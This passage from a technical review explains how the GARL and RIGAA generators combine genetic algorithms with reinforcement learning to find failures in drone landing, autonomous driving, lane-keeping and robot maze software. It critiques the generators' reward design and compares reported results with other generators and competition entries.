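Crossover and mutation produce new scenes. Crossover pairs neighbouring scenes in the list of selected parents and uses a single random cut. It moves whole genes, so a dog's type, starting point and speed stay together.

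Mutation works on single settings. When a setting is due to change, the program draws several candidate values at random from the permitted range. It adds up the distances from each candidate to that setting's values in the current generation, and keeps the candidate with the largest sum:

y′ = the candidate m for which Σ |m − y| is largest, with y running over the generation's values

Suppose a generation has three scenes, with fog at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, and the program draws three candidates.

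| Candidate | Distances to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.14 | 0.13, 0.11, 0.09 | 0.33 |

The new fog value is 0.14. Selecting candidates by this sum favors extreme values instead of filling gaps. Moving a candidate slightly to the right takes it farther from every existing value on its left and closer to every one on its right, so the sum falls until the candidate reaches the median of the existing values and rises after that. Because the sum is convex, the selected candidate is always the smallest or the largest in the set. With ten candidates drawn uniformly at random from GARL's weather range of 0 to 0.15, the largest is about 0.136 on average.

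Which end of the range scores higher depends on the mean of the existing values. If there are n values with mean ȳ and the range runs from 0 to L, the sum is nȳ at the bottom and n(L − ȳ) at the top, so the top scores higher whenever the mean is below the middle of the range. In the fog example the mean is 0.03, and the sums are 0.09 at the bottom and 0.36 at the top. Once enough high values have entered the population, the mean passes the middle and the bottom scores higher. Repeated mutation therefore tends to push the values towards both ends and leave few in the middle.

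A second example shows the gap this can leave. Suppose the existing fog values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.14 and 0.14, and the candidates are 0.012, 0.075 and 0.149. The distances to the existing values sum to 0.26 both for 0.075, which lies in the empty middle, and for 0.012, which nearly repeats two existing values. The candidate chosen is 0.149, with a sum of 0.296, although it is only 0.009 from two existing values.

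Mutations in the same generation can also resemble each other. If the program compares every child with the same set of existing values, all the fog values it mutates in that generation move towards the same end of the range.

Testers of ordinary software call this technique adaptive random testing. The generator draws some random inputs, often ten, and runs the one farthest from the inputs already tried (*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, 2020). For each setting, GARL measures "farthest" by adding up all the distances, a version that *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) calls maxi-sum. Another common version uses only the distance to the nearest existing value. In the second example, that distance is 0.002 for 0.012, 0.065 for 0.075 and 0.009 for 0.149, so this version would choose 0.075.

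Studies of how to choose varied items from a fixed collection have found a similar effect. *DisC Diversity* (2012) reports that selecting for the largest sum of distances tends to pick items from the outskirts of a dataset. In *The Most Dispersed Subset of Random Points in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, Cunden, Cuppone and colleagues (2026) prove that when the distances are squared and all the points lie on a line, a best choice always consists of a block from the far left and a block from the far right. The adaptive testing survey notes that even the nearest-value rule can place too many tests near the boundary, especially when there are many settings.

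GARL's diversity score, like its mutation rule, is convex, because it is an average of Euclidean distances. If the rest of the generation is fixed, a scene's score is highest at a corner of the scene space, where every setting is at one end of its range. Parameter distance across a whole test set also rises when values gather at the ends. For one setting that runs from 0 to 1, a large set of evenly spread values has an average distance of about 0.33. A set with half its values at 0 and half at 1 has an average of 0.5, although it contains only two different values.

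Extreme settings are sometimes a good choice for a tester, since the thickest permitted fog is more likely to hide a marker than moderate fog. But some failures depend on a value in the middle, such as the one position of the sun at which a tree's shadow falls across the marker. The mutation rule makes GARL less likely to find these failures, but it still can, because the first generation is random and many settings pass from parent to child without mutating.

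### Training the moving objects

The policy that moves an object receives four numbers, all measured from the marker:

S = (object x − marker x, object y − marker y, drone x − marker x, drone y − marker y)

Every half second, the policy picks one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay. "Up" and "down" are presumably directions on the map, since the four numbers contain no heights. A dog running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres between decisions. It can approach the marker diagonally only in right-angled steps, but Liang and colleagues say the short steps add up to paths that look close to realistic.

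A deep Q-network (DQN), the neural network described earlier that estimates the value of each action, learns the policy in about 12 hours. It trains in a surrogate, a simplified scene built with the same simulation engine as the full tests. The surrogate differs from them in several ways:

- There is one moving object instead of several.
- The marker always lies in the same place.
- Objects move without animation, which saves time.
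- The drone knows where the marker is and flies straight to it, without planning a route around obstacles.

Because positions are measured from the marker, the policy can work at other marker positions without the network relearning the same approach for each one. If the marker is at (10, 20), the dog at (16, 20) and the drone at (−2, 25), all in metres, the state is (6, 0, −12, 5). If the marker is instead at (0, 0), the dog at (6, 0) and the drone at (−12, 5), the state is the same, and so is the action.

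The small task also shortens training. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, this policy needed 800 episodes to converge, while an agent with the full range of choices needed 4,200. They credit the GA with the saving, though it does not have to run during training. The policy trains faster because the network only has to move one object, and the GA will set the weather and everything else later.

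The state omits the drone's height, so the policy cannot distinguish a drone 10 metres above the marker from one half a metre above it, although height matters a great deal for the timing of a collision. The state also omits trees, walls and the drone's speed. The network trains in a surrogate where the drone always flies straight, but in the full simulation the drone may have a planner that steers around obstacles. The policy still reacts to the drone's new position every half second, but it has not been trained against a drone that evades.

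For a scene with several moving objects, the program gives each one a copy of the trained network. Each copy receives only the positions of its own object, the drone and the marker. Two dogs can still arrive at the marker together, but they cannot coordinate so that one blocks the drone's view while the other waits below. Liang and colleagues list such cooperation as future work.

### Why a fully hidden marker earns nothing

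During training, the object earns a reward for hiding the marker from the drone's camera and another for colliding with the drone. The simulator provides an image in which every pixel carries the label of the thing it shows, so the program can measure how much of the marker is visible. At each step, the reward is:

R = S_gt / S_d + I, if the marker is partly hidden

R = I, if the marker is fully visible or not visible at all

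S_gt is the full area of the marker, S_d is its visible area, and I is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. Without a collision, the reward changes with the share of the marker that is hidden, as follows.

| Share of the marker hidden | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1% | 1.01 |
| half | 2 |
| nine tenths | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| all | 0 |

The reward rises faster and faster as the visible part of the marker shrinks, then drops to zero when the marker is fully hidden. If the marker fills 900 pixels, the reward is 900 when one pixel is visible and 0 when none are. The network is unlikely to learn where this drop occurs, because the hidden area depends on the drone's height and the object's shape, and neither is in the state.

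Liang and colleagues explain that the reward is zero in this case because the camera has detected no marker. The formula needs some exception anyway, since it would otherwise divide by zero. Giving no reward also makes practical sense, because the marker may lie outside the camera's view while the drone is still far away. If zero visible area earned a reward, the object would then receive it at every step of the approach, even if it stood on the far side of the map.

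The exception may even help to produce collisions, because a drone that can still see a corner of the marker may come down onto whatever is standing there, whereas one that never finds the marker does not begin its descent. But failing to land is also a kind of failure in Liang and colleagues' results, and a person standing squarely on the marker is an ordinary situation that the reward gives the policy no reason to create. A simple alternative would be a reward equal to the fraction of the marker that is hidden, given only when the marker lies within the camera's field of view. The reward would then be 0.5 for half cover and 1 for full cover, without a sudden drop.

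The collision bonus is small compared with the reward for hiding the marker. An object that keeps half the marker hidden for ten seconds makes 20 decisions and receives a total reward of 40, or about 26 with the discount factor of 0.95 used in the earlier examples. A collision adds 1 and ends the episode, which cuts off any further reward for hiding the marker. By the formula alone, an object gets more reward by lingering over part of the marker than by hitting the drone early. Collisions can still happen because the drone is descending towards the place where the object is lingering. *RLaGA* had no collision bonus and trained the object only to block the view.

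The reward does not depend on the landing software's own marker detector, so the same policy can test systems with different detectors. When Yao and colleagues trained an RL agent to fly a drone in search of a marker, they similarly left the detector out of training so that the agent could not learn to exploit the detector's quirks.

### One scene through the whole loop

This example uses the scene in the table of genes, with fog at 0.05 and a dog 6 metres east of the marker. The numbers that follow are also invented.

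The simulator loads the scene and the drone takes off. When the drone is 12 metres west and 5 metres north of the marker, the state is (6, 0, −12, 5), and the policy moves the dog left. Four such moves bring the dog to the marker in two seconds, well before the drone arrives. After that, the policy mostly keeps the dog still. The drone detects part of the marker, stops flying to the GPS coordinate and starts to descend. As it gets lower, the dog fills more of the image and the estimate of the marker's position drifts. The drone lands after 48 seconds, 1.8 metres from the centre, which is a failure because the limit is 1.5 metres.

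The GA records 1.8 for distance, 48 for time and, say, 0.21 for diversity. It compares this scene with two others from the same generation. In one, with fog at 0.03, the drone landed 1.1 metres off after 44 seconds, and the diversity score was 0.18. The dog scene beats it on all three scores. In the other, with fog at 0.01, the drone landed safely after 31 seconds, only 0.3 metres from the centre, but the diversity score was 0.34. The dog scene does not beat this one on diversity, because its settings are less unusual. The safe scene therefore stays in the first front next to the failure, and part of the budget will go to its descendants, which helps keep the population varied.

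Crossover now pairs the dog scene with the safe one and cuts both lists after the marker's position. One child gets the safe scene's weather and marker, and the dog from the other scene. Mutation then changes the child's fog from 0.01 to 0.14, as in the first fog example, and the simulator runs it.

The dog starts from the same point on the map as before, but the marker is somewhere else, so the policy sends the dog along a different path. If its route had been fixed in advance, the dog would have run to the old spot.

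The child gets its three scores and competes with its parents for a place in the next generation. The loop repeats until the search has used its budget of 400 runs. *RLaGA* ran 20 scenes per generation for 15 generations, or 300 runs, while 400 runs would give 20 generations of that size.

### A policy that stops learning before the search begins

According to the published description, Liang and colleagues train the policy entirely in the surrogate. Once the network has converged, they copy it into the full simulation and do not update it while the GA runs. The landing results therefore guide only the GA, which searches for scenes that are difficult for the drone when this particular policy moves the objects.

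Keeping the policy fixed during the search makes the scores comparable. If the policy improved during the search, a scene from the third generation would be tested with a weaker policy than a scene from the fifteenth. The GA would then have to rerun old scenes or compare scores produced by different policies. With a fixed policy, every run in the full simulator is also a test rather than a training run, and testers can reuse the same network on new maps and new versions of the landing software.

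Because the policy does not keep learning during testing, it cannot discover a weakness of the particular drone it is testing. Suppose a planner reacts late to anything that comes from behind. An agent that kept learning could learn to approach from behind more often. GARL can exploit the weakness only if the GA happens to place an object behind the drone and the existing policy then moves it in the right direction.

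A fixed policy also limits the variety of the attacks. If the network always takes the action with the highest estimated value, it will choose the same action whenever the four numbers are the same, regardless of the type of object or the landing system under test. The dog, the person and the bird differ in speed, shape and starting point, but they have all learned to head for the marker. The GA's diversity score does not correct for this, because it compares only the settings.

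## What the drone landing tests found

Liang and colleagues ran GARL in AirSim, an open-source drone simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They used two maps that copy real test fields, called Court and Lawn. Court has basketball courts and concrete, and represents hospital and industrial sites. Lawn is grassy and represents farmland. For each landing system on each map, they had GARL generate 400 scenarios, and they averaged the results of three repeats.

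Liang and colleagues tested three landing systems, each better than the last. The first looks for the marker with OpenCV, a library of conventional image-processing routines. The second instead uses TPHYolo, a neural network designed to detect small objects. The third adds EGO-Planner, and their industry partner already uses this version on real drones.

| Landing system | Marker detection | Route planning | Failures on Court | Failures on Lawn |
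|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV-MLS | conventional | none | 71.50% | 42.75% |
| TPHYolo-MLS | neural network | none | 30.96% | 38.25% |
| MM-MLS | neural network | EGO-Planner | 20.60% | 17.11% |

The neural detector cut the failure rate by about 41 percentage points on Court but by less than 5 on Lawn. Court has white lines, red surfaces and tree roots that a weak detector can mistake for a marker, while Lawn is a uniform green. Most failures on Lawn were collisions, so the planner helped more there, cutting the rate by 21 points compared with 10 on Court. The OpenCV system failed so often on Court through bad detection alone that the moving objects had little chance to affect the result. With the neural detector, the drone found the marker more often but could not avoid the objects that the learned policy had sent there.

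These rates depend heavily on the maps. Schroder and colleagues tested a similar combination of TPH-YOLO and EGO-Planner on ten maps, with ten scenarios each and bad weather in half of them. The system failed in 58% of runs, roughly three times the rate GARL found for MM-MLS, even though they didn't search for harder scenarios. Most failures were collisions, mainly near buildings, where the planner rejected every path or fell back on an unsafe straight line. The two studies used different flight controllers and scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure the value of search, but it shows that tests on two maps can miss situations in which the same kind of software often fails.

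### Causes of the five failure types

Liang and colleagues watched the recordings to find out what lay behind the five types of failure.

Landings in the wrong place came from false detections. In one run, the detector mistook a patch of ground for the marker, probably because of a reflection, and the drone kept descending after the detector stopped detecting the patch. In another, the drone landed on marker 3 although its target was marker 0. The detector missed other markers because of partial cover, clutter or extreme weather.

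Collisions with fixed objects happened when the marker lay close to branches. The drone strayed only slightly from its planned path, but the planner had left too little room for even a small deviation.

In the dog collisions, the drone did not change its descent as the animal approached. A dog is close to the ground, so it barely altered the depth data that EGO-Planner uses to detect obstacles. EGO-Planner could also crash when an object moved beneath the landing drone. At close range, it could miscalculate the object's volume and treat the end of the planned path as inside an obstacle. It then stopped with an error, which halted the landing. Making the planner more sensitive to low objects might therefore prevent some dog collisions but cause more planner crashes.

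Liang and colleagues classify a test as a failure if the drone never lands or its planner crashes above the marker, even though the drone neither collides nor lands off target in these cases.

### Comparison with five other generators

For the comparison, Liang and colleagues used only MM-MLS, the strongest of the three systems. They ran GARL against five other generators:

- **Random generation** picks the scene settings at random, along with a starting point and destination for each moving object.
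- **The GA alone** adapts MOSAT, a generator built for testing cars. It uses GARL's fitness scores and also evolves each object's destination, which fixes the object's movement before the flight.
- **The learned policy in random scenes** uses GARL's trained policy but no genetic algorithm.
- **Online RL** has one agent change the weather and time of day, as well as move the objects, during the flight.
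- **Offline RL** has an agent edit the scene between flights, for example by shifting the marker or an object's starting point.

Each pair of figures in the table gives Court first and Lawn second. Parameter distance measures how varied the scenes were, and trajectory coverage measures how much of the airspace the failing flights entered.

| Generator | Failure rate (%) | Runs until the tenth failure | Parameter distance | Trajectory coverage (%) |
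|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARL | 20.60 / 17.11 | 42 / 76 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 11.24 / 11.94 |
| Learned policy, random scenes | 14.19 / 13.53 | 67 / 108 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 8.43 / 8.43 |
| GA alone | 14.25 / 9.23 | 73 / 113 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 4.92 / 8.43 |
| Online RL | 12.75 / 5.94 | 104 / 141 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 4.92 / 7.03 |
| Random | 9.37 / 8.52 | 205 / 112 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 3.51 / 4.92 |
| Offline RL | 2.25 / 2.13 | never reached | 0.12 / 0.12 | 1.41 / 3.51 |

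GARL came first on every measure in the table, but its headline figures exaggerate its lead because both use offline RL, a weak baseline. Liang and colleagues report gains of up to 18.35% in failure rate and 58% in diversity. The first is the difference in percentage points between GARL's 20.60% and offline RL's 2.25% on Court, and the second compares parameter distances of 0.19 and 0.12. Offline RL found only about nine failures in 400 runs, far fewer than random generation, so a tester would have no reason to choose it. The abstract of *RLaGA*, their paper on the earlier version, reported a gain of up to 22.19% and nearly double the diversity.

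GARL's gains over stronger methods were smaller but still useful. Its failure rate was about twice that of random generation on both maps. It was higher than the GA alone by 6.35 points on Court and 7.88 on Lawn, and higher than the learned policy in random scenes by 6.41 points on Court and 3.58 on Lawn. GARL's parameter distance was 19% higher than that of the GA alone.

Liang and colleagues had to adapt the baselines because they found little earlier work on testing marker-based landing. They gave the baselines fitness or reward functions like GARL's, so every method except random generation was optimized for similar goals. But a reward designed for an agent that moves one object may work less well for an agent that also controls the weather. The online RL agent also had a harder task that takes far longer to learn.

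They also left out adaptive stress testing with a backward algorithm, a relevant competing method in which an RL agent starts from an expert's example of a failure and learns to reproduce it from progressively earlier points. Liang and colleagues say they could not obtain such examples because RL on the full task failed to converge even in the simplified simulator. This is hard to reconcile with their report that it converged after 4,200 episodes.

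### What each half of GARL contributed

The learned policy and the GA each helped more when the other was present. On Lawn, evolving the scenes raised the failure rate by only 0.71 points when the objects followed fixed routes, but by 3.58 points when the learned policy moved them. On Court, the gains were 4.88 and 6.41 points. This is probably because a dog on a fixed route rarely meets the drone, whatever the weather, while a dog that heads for the marker gives the GA more chances to find a dangerous combination.

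The GA made the most difference on Court, where lines and roots can confuse the detector. The algorithm can place the marker among them and keep the positions that lead to failures. The grass on Lawn looks much the same everywhere, so moving the marker has less effect.

However, the GA did not add any new types of failure. Of the six generators, only GARL and the learned policy in random scenes found collisions with moving objects and planner crashes. Both failures require an object to be near or beneath the drone at the right moment, which is much easier to arrange during the flight than before it. Online RL could also move objects during the flight but found neither type, so the generator needed a task small enough to learn as well as the ability to react.

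The GA and the learned policy also added different kinds of variety. On Court, the GA alone and the policy in random scenes failed almost equally often, at 14.25% and 14.19%, so the number of failures does not distort the comparison of their coverage scores. The policy led to failures in more parts of the airspace, with failing flights covering 8.43% of it, against 4.92% for the GA alone, though longer detours may also have raised the policy's score. The GA produced more varied scenes, with a parameter distance of 0.16, against 0.13 for the policy.

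The GA-only baseline lacks the learned policy, but it also uses standard mutation instead of GARL's rule, which favours extreme settings. Some of GARL's lead over this baseline, particularly in parameter distance, may therefore come from the mutation rule. The comparison with the learned policy in random scenes is a cleaner ablation because it replaces only the GA.

Three repeats leave some doubt about the smaller differences. If all 1,200 runs behind each rate were independent, the difference between GARL's rate and that of the learned policy run in random scenes would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 6.41-point gain on Court would then be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the 3.58-point gain on Lawn would be less certain. But the runs are not independent, because each evolved scene inherits settings from its parents, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

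The number of runs needed to reach ten failures gives a rough idea of whether the search improved as it went on. On Court, a steady failure rate of 20.60% would produce the tenth failure after about 49 runs (10/0.206). GARL reached it after 42, so there is no sign of steady improvement there, and any benefit from evolving the scenes must have come early. On Lawn it took 76 runs instead of the expected 58, which would fit a search that started slowly and improved. Three repeats are too few to confirm either pattern.

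By the same calculation, the random baseline's 9.37% failure rate on Court means its tenth failure should have come after about 107 runs, but the reported figure is 205. Random generation does not learn from earlier runs, so failures should be as likely early on as later. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large across three repeats, so one of the two reported figures is probably wrong.

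### Reproducing the failures with a real drone

Liang and colleagues reproduced four of the five failure types with a small drone running MM-MLS, the system with the planner. The drone carried a depth camera and a Jetson Nano, a compact onboard computer.

The researchers tested both detection failures over a lakeside lawn in sunny weather. The drone flew at 5 metres above a marker 0.75 metres wide, half the size of the marker in the simulator. In one test, the detector mistook a person in a black hoodie for the marker. In another, it found the marker but lost it when a branch partly covered it.

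To test the failures that involved moving objects, the team had the drone hover while its software planned a landing but did not carry it out. This let them see how the software reacted without risking a crash. A ball moved across the depth camera's view without changing the depth data, which suggests that the planner would not have avoided it. When someone quickly moved a chair beneath the drone, the planner stopped with the same error as in the simulator.

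The team did not reproduce a collision with a fixed object, because the drone would have had to fly its planned path close to real branches.

These tests make it less likely that the four faults are products of the simulator, but they do not show how many of GARL's failing scenarios would also fail in real flight. Liang and colleagues worked out the causes from the simulations, then staged situations with the same causes, but they could not control fog, snow or dust. In the ball test, they observed only a gap in the depth data and inferred that a collision could follow.

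The simulations don't include GPS error, because AirSim gives the drone its exact position and offers no way to change that. The offset between the marker and its GPS coordinate partly makes up for this, but it stays the same during a run, while a real GPS error can grow or shrink as the drone descends. In Schroder and colleagues' real flights, GPS drift was the most serious new problem. It put false obstacles into the drone's map and sometimes left the planner without a valid route.

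Limited onboard computing power can cause further failures. Schroder and colleagues' newest system, which replaced EGO-Planner with a planner that uses a map of all obstacles seen so far, landed successfully in 84% of simulated runs on a desktop computer. When the landing software ran on a Jetson Nano, a small computer, with the flight still simulated, success fell to 72% and collisions rose from 3.33% to 14%. The Nano sometimes failed to plan a new path before the drone reached a newly discovered obstacle. GARL's simulations used a powerful desktop graphics card, so they may have missed such failures.

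### GARL adapted to city and highway traffic

In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted GARL to driving and compared it with newer generators. GARL's lead author also led this study, so it is not an independent replication, but it is a cleaner test of the learned policy.

The tests ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the simulator CARLA. Each scenario had 20 moving vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Apollo failed if it collided with another vehicle, crossed a solid lane line, ran a red light, or stood still for more than 15 seconds with a clear route ahead. Each method had 400 runs per map, and the results are averages of four repeats.

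The GA-only baseline, again based on MOSAT, evolved a fixed sequence of ten actions for each object. The adapted GARL used the same mutation and fitness scores, but a learned policy chose the actions during the run. A third setup kept that policy and replaced the GA with PToP, the method that *From Particles to Perils* introduces for choosing starting positions.

| CARLA map | GA alone | GARL | PToP with the same learned policy |
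|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, compact urban | 19.38% | 18.06% | 20.94% |
| Town 4, highway | 15.69% | 15.00% | 18.75% |
| Town 7, rural | 24.00% | 24.63% | 28.00% |
| Town 10, large city | 17.38% | 17.89% | 21.31% |

The learned policy's lead in failure rate, which was more than 6 percentage points on both maps in the drone tests, disappeared in the Apollo tests. GARL had a slightly lower failure rate than the GA alone on two maps and a slightly higher one on the other two. The policy did move the surrounding objects over more of the road network on all four maps, for example 48.6% against 38.6% in Town 1. But this measure counts where the objects went in all runs, including those without a failure, so it does not show that Apollo failed in more ways.

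The difference between drones and cars may explain some of this. In traffic with 20 moving objects, even vehicles with fixed action sequences will often get in the tested car's way, while a dog on a fixed route can easily miss a landing drone. The learned policy also had a simpler reward, which only encouraged each object to approach the tested car, and its lane-change actions are of little use on roads with a single lane in each direction.

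Replacing the GA with PToP raised the failure rate by 2.9 to 3.8 points on every map. PToP first picks a scene by adaptive random testing, using the distance to the nearest earlier scene. It then moves the surrounding objects towards starting positions that a trained model rates as dangerous, while a repulsion term pushes those positions apart. *From Particles to Perils* attributes the GA's weaker results to later generations repeatedly copying the first few dangerous arrangements that appear. GARL's separation of scene selection from the learned policy does not depend on a GA, and these results suggest that another method can choose better scenes for the same policy.

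### Drone-testing competitions

In the yearly UAV Testing Competition, organisers run and score test generators under common rules. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition. The generators place up to four boxes in the path of a drone that runs PX4-Avoidance, an open-source obstacle-avoidance system. The boxes must stand on the ground, be more than 10 metres tall and leave the drone a possible route. A test is critical if the drone passes within 1.5 metres of a box. Because the boxes cannot move, the competition cannot test GARL's main strength, but it can still compare learning with other ways of setting a scene.

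The score of a single test favours close passes, few boxes and short flights:

score = 10 × points / (boxes² × minutes)

A pass within 0.25 metres earns 5 points, one between 0.25 and 1 metre earns 2, and one between 1 and 1.5 metres earns 1. A two-minute flight with two boxes and a pass within 0.25 metres scores 50/8, or 6.25. The same flight with three boxes would score 2.8.

One 2025 entry, TGen-UQ, used RL. It combined Q-learning with an upper confidence bound, a rule that gives a bonus to actions the program has seldom tried (Javadi and Birchler, 2025, *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*). When Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the results, TGen-UQ had produced 5, 6 and 6 tests on three missions, of which 1, 1 and 0 were critical. It still ranked first, first and second for diversity, which the 2025 score measured by how little the boxes in different tests overlapped, regardless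 of whether the drone came close to any of them. The overall ranking gave failures three times the weight of diversity, and TGen-UQ came fourth of seven in a table that also includes Shrinah and colleagues' own later generator.

The overall winner at both 2025 venues used neither a GA nor RL. The generator, described by Shrinah and Eder (2025) in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, relies on knowledge of how the drone plans its route. It puts one box across the flight path, off centre, so that the drone turns towards the shorter side. It places a longer box at right angles to the first, close enough to force the drone into an S-shaped path between them. A simplified simulator, about ten times as fast as the full one, then rejects layouts that are unlikely to produce a close pass. In Shrinah and colleagues' recalculation, this generator had 24 critical tests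 across the three missions, against TGen-UQ's 2. However, it had few competitors at SBFT, where Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*, report only two submitted tools and a baseline.

In 2026, the organisers began scoring the variety of the boxes and of the flight paths separately. Shrinah and colleagues used the new rules to compare their surrogate-assisted generator with three others. Their generator produced the most varied boxes on all three missions, and 58 of its 60 evaluated tests were critical, but it ranked third or fourth for variety of flight paths. A generator called TLQD produced the most varied flight paths on every mission and had 21 critical tests. Shrinah and colleagues suggest that their boxes may have been too small to push the drone far off course, so different layouts led to similar flights.

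## Roads and mazes: reinforcement learning supplies the first generation

RIGAA (reinforcement learning informed genetic algorithm for autonomous systems testing) reverses the roles in GARL. An RL agent builds complete scenarios, and a GA uses them as part of its first population. Humeniuk and colleagues presented it in 2023 and published a journal version in 2024. They used it to test a car that must stay in its lane and a four-legged robot that must walk through a maze. Only the car or robot moves during a run, so RIGAA works offline and has no adversary.

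### Building a scenario one piece at a time

A road is a list of up to 30 segments. Each segment has a type (straight, left bend or right bend), a length from 5 to 50 metres and an angle from 5 to 85 degrees. Straights use only the length and bends use only the angle. The program turns the list into a smooth two-lane road on a 200 by 200 metre map. A valid road stays on the map, has no overly sharp turns and does not cross itself.

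A maze is a room of 40 by 40 metres, divided into 40 rows, each one metre deep. Every row has one wall, described by its direction (horizontal or vertical), position and size. The start and the goal are the same in every maze. In a valid maze, the walls fit inside the room and leave at least one open path to the goal.

These limits make each choice depend on the earlier ones. A right-hand bend of 80 degrees may be harmless at the start of a road, but after three similar bends it can make the road cross itself. RL suits this kind of problem because the agent sees the unfinished scenario before each choice.

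At the start of each episode, the program picks the first segment or wall at random and fills the rest of the list with zeros. The agent then chooses all three attributes of the next element, and continues until the list is full or the scenario becomes invalid. It has 2 × 7 × 37 = 518 options for each wall. For each road segment it has 3 × 25 × 35 = 2,625, but only 95 of these produce different segments, because the angle has no effect on straights and the length has no effect on bends.

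The agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains two neural networks. The actor assigns a probability to each option, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. When a choice turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. The actor chooses at random according to these probabilities, so the same trained agent can build many different scenarios.

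### A reward that needs no simulator

The natural reward would be how badly the car or robot performs, but measuring this in a simulator at every training step would take too long. A run takes 5 to 10 seconds in the robot's simulator, MuJoCo, and 10 to 40 seconds in the car's, BeamNG.tech. Humeniuk and colleagues trained the maze agent for 500,000 steps and the road agent for 2.5 million. With a run at every step, training would have taken one to two months for mazes and between nine months and three years for roads.

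They therefore used surrogate rewards that take about 0.1 seconds to compute for a maze and 0.01 seconds for a road, which cut training to about 14 hours and 7 hours. For mazes, the surrogate is the length of the path from start to goal:

R_s = Σ √((xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² + (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

One example maze scores 58 and another 220, almost four times the room's diagonal. A longer path usually has more turns and gives the robot more chances to get stuck. But the surrogate doesn't account for how the robot walks, so a short path with one awkward corner gets a low score even if the robot always falls there.

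For roads, the program drives a very simple car along the route. The car has a position, a heading and a speed, and keeps steering towards the nearest point on the road. The surrogate is its largest distance from the road during the drive:

R_s = max dᵢ

Humeniuk and colleagues tuned this car so that its path resembled those recorded in BeamNG.tech. It starts at a speed of 15 and updates every 0.7 seconds. If the speed is in metres per second, the car travels about 10 metres between corrections, so it easily overshoots a sharp bend. AmbieGen, the group's earlier generator, already included a similar model. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses this model as a benchmark and notes that it treats the car as a point and the road as a line without lanes.

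The agent's full reward adds several bonuses to the surrogate, and replaces the whole sum with a penalty if the scenario is invalid.

| Part of the reward | Maze | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, R_s | path length | largest deviation |
| Improvement | change in R_s since the last step | change in R_s since the last step |
| Bonus for a hard scenario | R_s again, if above 110 | R_s again, if above 5 |
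| Bonus for an unused attribute value | 10 | 1 |
| Penalty for an invalid scenario | −100 | −50 |

Suppose the largest deviation on an unfinished road is 4. The agent adds a bend with an angle it has not used before, and the deviation rises to 6. The agent receives 6 for the surrogate, 2 for the improvement, 6 for passing the threshold and 1 for the new angle, for a total of 15. If the next segment repeats earlier values and leaves the deviation at 6, the agent receives 12. If that segment makes the road cross itself, the agent receives −50 and the episode ends.

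The agent therefore does best by creating one very difficult bend early and then keeping the road valid for as long as possible. A second difficult bend adds little unless it is more difficult than the first, because the surrogate records only the largest deviation.

### Keeping the agent from repeating itself

The bonus for unused values is 1 point out of 15 in the example, which is too small to guarantee variety. It also seems to reward variety within a scenario rather than between scenarios. If the program resets its count of used values every episode, an agent that always builds the same varied road will get the full bonus each time.

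Variety between scenarios depends more on the entropy coefficient. Entropy measures how evenly the actor spreads its probabilities p over the options:

H = −Σ p ln p

H is 1.10 if the three segment types are equally likely, and 0.11 if one has a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. PPO adds H, multiplied by the coefficient, to the quantity it maximizes, so a larger coefficient discourages the actor more strongly from settling on one option.

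Humeniuk and colleagues found that with the coefficient at 0, the default in their software, the agent kept repeating one sequence of actions and its scenarios varied little. When the coefficient was too high, training became unstable and the agent sometimes did no better than random generation. They settled on 0.005 for both tasks by trial and error. Another task or reward may need a different value, so anyone who adapts RIGAA should check the variety of the agent's scenarios as well as its average reward.

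### From the first population to the test suite

In the standard set-up, the first population has 150 scenarios. The trained agent builds each one with a probability of 0.4 and a random generator builds the others, so about 60 come from the agent. The agent has no role after this.

The search then runs NSGA-II with two objectives, failure and novelty. For the car, the failure score is the largest share of its area that leaves the lane, and a run counts as a failure if that share exceeds 85%. For the robot, the score is higher when it reaches fewer of the waypoints along the path. Novelty is a scenario's average Jaccard distance from the most challenging scenarios, where the distance between two scenarios is the share of elements they do not have in common.

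Mutation either swaps two elements within a scenario or changes one attribute, such as the angle of a bend. The program removes near-duplicates in every generation. At the end, the best 30 scenarios become the test suite.

Agent-built scenarios can spread quickly through the population if they are fitter than the random ones, because they are selected as parents more often. But if they are too similar, the search starts with fewer patterns to combine. The agent therefore has to build scenarios that are difficult and varied.

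### How good the agent's scenarios are

Humeniuk and colleagues first compared the agent with random generation, without any GA. Each method produced 30 suites of 30 scenarios per task. On the surrogate, the agent's mazes were 52.4% fitter than the random ones, and its roads 79.8%. But the random mazes were 4.46% more diverse, and the random roads 14.3%.

They then ran ten suites from each generator in the full simulators. The agent's scenarios were still fitter, by 34.5% for the robot and 88.5% for the car, so at least some of what it learned from the surrogates carried over. The advantage was much more consistent for roads than for mazes, where the statistical effect was small. This suggests that path length is a weaker predictor of the robot's failures.

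### Why the share of RL scenarios hardly matters

To choose how much of the first population should come from RL, Humeniuk and colleagues ran the search 30 times at each of five settings, using the surrogate instead of the simulator. The table's 0% row comes from a separate experiment with the same search and a random start.

| Share from RL | Maze fitness | Maze diversity | Road fitness | Road diversity |
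|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 182.0 | 0.764 | 8.38 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 205.7 | 0.775 | 8.98 | 0.812 |
| 40% | 207.9 | 0.782 | 9.08 | 0.813 |
| 60% | 208.3 | 0.773 | 9.05 | 0.809 |
| 80% | 211.4 | 0.780 | 8.84 | 0.816 |
| 100% | 213.7 | 0.771 | 9.12 | 0.801 |

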